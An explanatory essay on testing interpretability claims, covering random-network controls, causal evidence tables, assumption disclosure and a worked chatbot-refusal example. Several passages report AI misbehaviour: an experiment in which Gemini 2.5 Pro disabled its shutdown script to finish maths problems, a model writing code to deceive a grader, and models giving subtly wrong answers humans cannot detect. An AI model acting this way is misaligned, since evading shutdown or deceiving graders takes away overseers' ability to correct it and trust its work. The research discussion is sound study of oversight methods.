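In a post about their results, Karvonen and colleagues give several reasons why CHIVE may be unfair to the tools. Most of the behaviours in CHIVE are simple, such as a coding mistake or an odd choice in a story. A model that writes code to deceive a grader may represent what it is doing more distinctly than a model does in these simple cases. Auditors also tend to follow up unusually specific or surprising readings, and these may be more informative than the average reading in the test. System cards often make claims about what a model believed or knew, not about what would have changed its behaviour.

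Karvonen and colleagues add that claims about what a model believes often suggest a cause. Mythos Preview's view that its workaround was legitimate is reassuring only if the model would have held back had it viewed the workaround as illegitimate, and the reading doesn't show that. The researchers conclude that causal claims based on these tools are suggestive evidence at most until an experiment supports them. They also note that most case studies in system cards don't report what someone could have concluded from the conversation alone. Adding that comparison would take little effort and would show which findings depend on the tools.

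One of the researchers argues, in a comment on a version of the same post titled *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, that the tools should be most useful where experiments on the prompt are hardest. It is difficult to build a convincing scenario in which a model has the chance to kill someone, so researchers may not be able to vary how realistic the test is. A model might also give subtly wrong answers that no human can detect, while its activations represent them as wrong. CHIVE excludes such cases by design because it only finds causes that an edit to the prompt can change.

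The same researcher had still thought the tools might help with CHIVE's behaviours, and thought less of the tools when they didn't help. Some of the causes are far from obvious. In one case, Qwen3-8B had to choose two television shows from a list of 14 and always included *Phineas and Ferb*. In its reasoning, the model attributed this choice to the show's popularity. The show was first on the list, and when the agent moved it to the end, the model chose it in 4 of 30 responses. A tool that revealed the importance of list position would have been useful here, and an overseer would need it to do so reliably in cases that nobody can rerun.

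## Which tests does a given claim need?

The evidence a claim needs depends on its wording, and the table gives the minimum for five common cases. In the table, X can be an attribute of the input or something inside the network, and Y is an output.

| Claim | Minimum evidence |
|---|---|
| "X accompanies Y" | X predicts Y on new cases, and does so better than a simple baseline. |
| "X changes Y on average" | Setting X to different values across many inputs changes Y more than a placebo edit or a random change of the same size. |
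| "Y happened here because of X" | In reruns of this case, Y mostly disappears when X changes and mostly stays when something else changes. |
| "This component carries X" | Swapping the component's activation between inputs that differ in X changes the output as X would, including on new inputs. Swaps between inputs with the same X do not. |
| "This is the mechanism" | The account predicts the results of swaps throughout the network, as in causal scrubbing, and a search finds no rival that does as well. |

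The first three rows correspond to Pearl's three levels. The fourth adds a claim about what an activation means, and the fifth adds a claim that no other account fits. A claim can be true even if the one in the row above it is false. For example, X may have caused Y in one case even though its effects on Y average to zero across cases.

A claim softened with "may" stays in the same row of the table. In the coding scheme that Joshi and colleagues used to compare wording with evidence, "may encode" counts as the same claim as "encodes", stated less confidently. By this scheme, papers about finding circuits overstated an average of 64% of their claims, compared with 35% for papers about practical applications, which tend to describe how well a tool performs.

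### Running the same analysis on a random network

A method can produce a convincing result that has nothing to do with what the model learned. To check for this, researchers replace the trained weights with random numbers, keep the architecture, and repeat the analysis. If the random network gives an equally good result, the original result is not evidence of anything the model learned.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) applied this control to saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that supposedly mattered most to an image classifier. They randomised a network's layers one after another, starting from the output. Maps from the plain gradient and GradCAM changed, but maps from Guided BackProp and Guided GradCAM stayed almost the same even when the whole network was random. Those maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which outlines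 objects without using any trained model.

Some maps look right because they copy the input. One method multiplies each pixel's value by the model's slope at that pixel. A black pixel has the value 0, so it scores 0 whatever the model's weights are. The map of a white digit on a black background therefore always shows the digit. In one example from Adebayo and colleagues, a bird remained visible in the map after they randomised many of the model's layers, although the signs of the scores no longer matched the originals.

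The result of this check depends on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) ran it on images with several objects, only one of which determined the right answer, and Guided BackProp passed. Failing the check on one dataset therefore doesn't show that a method always ignores the model.

### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found spots in its brain that predicted the emotions in the photographs. The analysis tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests, so some matched by chance.

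Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, found a similar result in a randomly initialised BERT. Several patterns in its activations correlated with whether a film review was positive, and a probe could predict this better than chance. They propose comparing each result with results from many random networks:

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (1 + number of random networks).

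If 4 of 100 random networks match the trained model, p is 5/101, or just under 0.05.

They tried this on three probing tasks with 100 random networks each. For sentiment, every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than the random networks. For parts of speech, only the middle layers did significantly better than the random networks. The third task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from a small Pythia model's activations. The random networks for this task kept the trained embeddings, the numbers that represent each token before the first layer. The embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45, and passing them through random layers lowered it to 0.38. The trained layers improved slightly on the embeddings, and by the end of the network they did clearly better than the random layers.

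Random networks do well on such tasks because much of the information is already in the words. A random network gives "excellent" and "awful" different activations, and a probe can learn which is which. Sentiment is still decodable from BERT's layers, but the probe is poor evidence that BERT computed it. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment, since its advantage over the random networks grew in later layers.

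Feature labels have the same problem. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models and on randomised versions of them. For the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the labels predicted activation about equally well in both versions. But features in the trained model's later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, while those from random networks often responded to only one or a few, which makes a feature easy to label.

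In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained model but fixed parts of the autoencoder at random values. These autoencoders scored 0.87 for label quality, and fully trained ones scored 0.90. On a causal test of whether features allow targeted edits, the random versions scored 0.73 and the trained ones 0.72. One of the three random versions could still learn something, because each feature's direction could turn by up to 37 degrees from its starting point. Even so, a successful intervention is weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the model's own features.

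A random network can't serve as a control for every claim. For example, it can't test an explanation of refusals, because it outputs gibberish and never refuses a request. It can still test the probe or the search that picked out a direction. Random directions in the trained model can test the intervention. Méloux and colleagues also suggest partly trained models, shuffled labels and random rotations of the activations. Some of these controls take no more than a single run, and 20 random draws are enough to reach a p-value below 0.05.

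### Explanations as estimates

Méloux and colleagues go further and propose treating an explanation as a statistical estimate, like the measured effect of a drug. Researchers first decide which questions about the model the explanation should answer, which explanations to consider, and how to score a wrong answer. The error of an explanation e is then

L(e) = E[D(the model's answer to q, the answer e predicts)],

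where D measures the disagreement and the average runs over the questions q. Interchange-intervention accuracy is one example. It equals 1 − L when each question is an interchange intervention and D is 0 for a right prediction and 1 for a wrong one. Researchers should report how uncertain the estimate is, and if several explanations have the lowest error, they should report all of them.

A small example shows why the choice of test matters. Units A and B both copy the same input, which is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. Suppose the only test is whether a circuit gives the right output when everything outside it is set to zero. A alone, B alone and the two together all pass. Choosing the smallest circuit doesn't single one out, because A alone and B alone are the same size.

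Intervening on the units separates the rival accounts. If a researcher sets A to 1 when the input is 0, the output is 1, but the account that includes only B predicts 0. Setting B to 1 instead rules out the account that includes only A, so the account with both units remains. In a large network, nobody knows in advance which interventions will separate the rival accounts.

### Stating the assumptions

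An intervention supports a causal claim only under certain assumptions. For example, a patch shows how a model normally works only if the patch doesn't activate a pathway that is usually inactive. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, examined whether papers state such assumptions.

None of the 10 audited papers had a section on the assumptions behind its causal claims, though six discussed them in part. Five papers treated a validation score, such as how well a circuit reproduces the model's output, as support for a causal claim without stating what else had to be true. Three more did the same but added caveats. The other two kept the score separate from the assumptions. Both were studies of how methods fail, and one was Makelov and colleagues' work on misleading patches.

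Two people then coded 30 papers and again found no such section. Either 19 or 26 of the papers used validation scores in place of assumptions, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements.

These counts are weak evidence about the field. Lin and Liu picked the 10 papers deliberately, and only one person coded them. The coders of the 30 papers saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, so they couldn't tell whether the main text had a section on assumptions. They agreed in only 57% of cases on how fully a paper disclosed its assumptions (a kappa of 0.26, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Lin and Liu take this as a sign that papers are unclear, but an unclear coding scheme would also make coders disagree.

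Their proposal doesn't depend on the counts. They ask papers to do five things:

1. State in the abstract whether the claim is causal.
2. If it is, name the strategy that supports it.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with the evidence for each.
4. For each core assumption, test it, show how the conclusions change without it, or state what finding would count against it.
5. Discuss how the conclusions change if key assumptions fail.

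For the John and Mary circuit, the assumptions would include that the circuit contains every route to the answer and that patching doesn't activate a parallel route. Lin and Liu acknowledge that such sections could become boilerplate. The fourth requirement gives some protection against this, because a reader can check whether anyone has since reported the finding it names.

### Testing one claim in order

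Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a cocktail recipe for a party "after my last school exam", and it refuses. A developer concludes that the chatbot refused because it took the user for a minor. This claim is about one case and about something inside the model, its estimate of the user's age, so it needs the evidence in the third and fourth rows of the table. The developer can start with the tests in the first two rows, which take less work.

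The developer first trains a probe on conversations with users of known age, then compares its scores for cocktail requests that the model refused and those it answered. If the scores are no higher for the refusals, the claim fails its first test. The claim also fails if a 45-year-old teacher mentions marking exams and the probe classifies them as a minor, because the probe is then detecting talk of school rather than age. A probe trained on a random network might detect such words just as well.

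Next, the developer rewrites several hundred requests to make the user seem older or younger and, as a control, paraphrases them without changing the user's apparent age. If the claim is right, the model should refuse less often when the user seems older and more often when the user seems younger. If the age edits change the refusal rate no more than the paraphrases do, there is little reason to think age affects whether this model refuses, although it could still have done so in this one conversation.

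To find out, the developer reruns the conversation itself, 30 times for each version. The results might look like this.

| Wording of the request | Refusals |
|---|---|
| "after my last school exam" (original) | 27 |
| "once my final exam at school is over" (placebo) | 26 |
| "after my last shift at the hospital" | 2 |
| "on Friday" | 4 |

These invented results support the claim. If the model had also refused the hospital worker 26 times, the claim would be false, because the model would be refusing cocktail recipes to adults too. The last row rules out the explanation that the model refuses anyone who hasn't shown that they are an adult. If the model had refused 26 times when the request gave no clue to age, that explanation would still be possible, because mentioning the exam would have made no difference.

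The edits still don't show that the model estimated the user's age. It may have learned to refuse any request that mentions both school and alcohol. To test this, the developer leaves the words as they are and looks for a direction in the activations that represents the age estimate. The developer then repeats the run that led to the refusal, replacing the value along that direction with the value from an adult's conversation. If the refusal depended on the age estimate, the model should no longer refuse, and it should give a higher number when asked to guess the user's age.

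Three results would count against the claim at this step. The refusal might remain after the swap, though this could also happen because another part of the network acts as a backup. A value from another minor's conversation might remove the refusal just as well, which would mean that the age estimate didn't make the difference. The swap might also make the model answer requests it refuses to everyone, such as how to build a bomb, which would suggest that the direction controls refusal in general.

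The developer's claim doesn't need the evidence in the last row of the table, because the claim doesn't describe how the model estimates age or rule out other routes to refusal. A claim that the model has an age check that blocks requests about alcohol would need that evidence. Such a check should treat a 14-year-old and a 16-year-old the same, so the claim would fail if swapping the activations at the check between their conversations changed the refusal rate. It would also fail if a rival explanation without an age check predicted all the same results.

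Developers could also build models that need fewer of these tests. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, a model from their company, Guide Labs. It has a layer of labelled concepts, and the score of each possible token is an exact sum that includes each concept's contribution. If one concept were "the user is a minor", a developer could read its contribution directly and turn it down. But someone would still have to check that the concept responds to age and not to mentions of school. In the company's own tests, the model comes within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation.

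### When correlation is enough

A company that wants to send likely minors to a more cautious version of its chatbot needs only an accurate probe, as it would to flag dangerous requests, so the first row of the table is enough.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Neel Nanda and others at Google DeepMind, extends this argument to research on model internals in general. They recommend judging a method by its results on a proxy task, which is a measurable stand-in for a real goal. Their team spent much of 2024 working on sparse autoencoders, partly to make them reproduce activations more closely. The team later decided that it had learned far more from practical tests, such as whether probes built on autoencoder features work better on new kinds of data.

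They also recommend trying the simplest method first, which is sometimes a causal test. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems and sometimes disabled the shutdown script when it learned that it would be shut down before it had finished. Its chain of thought suggested that it was confused about which instruction came first. When the researchers added that shutdown took absolute precedence, it always complied. They concluded that the model had been confused, but a model that preferred to finish its task and obeyed only firm orders might also have complied.

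Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy task supports conclusions about other conditions only if it rules out explanations that would work on the proxy but fail elsewhere. If the company's probe relies on minors mentioning exams and teachers, it would miss many of them in the summer holidays. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives a similar warning about a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now". Méloux and colleagues add that a test of usefulness can itself produce spurious findings if it has no random baseline.

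The two sides therefore agree that a correlation can be enough while conditions stay the same. The company can also test its probe on new conversations every month without learning why it works. This is harder for rare and serious failures, because there may be few new cases to test on before one does harm. Causal evidence has limits too, since an intervention that works on today's prompts may not work on tomorrow's, but it can show which changes to worry about. If edits show that the probe responds to age even when nobody mentions school, the company has some reason to expect the probe to work during the school holidays.
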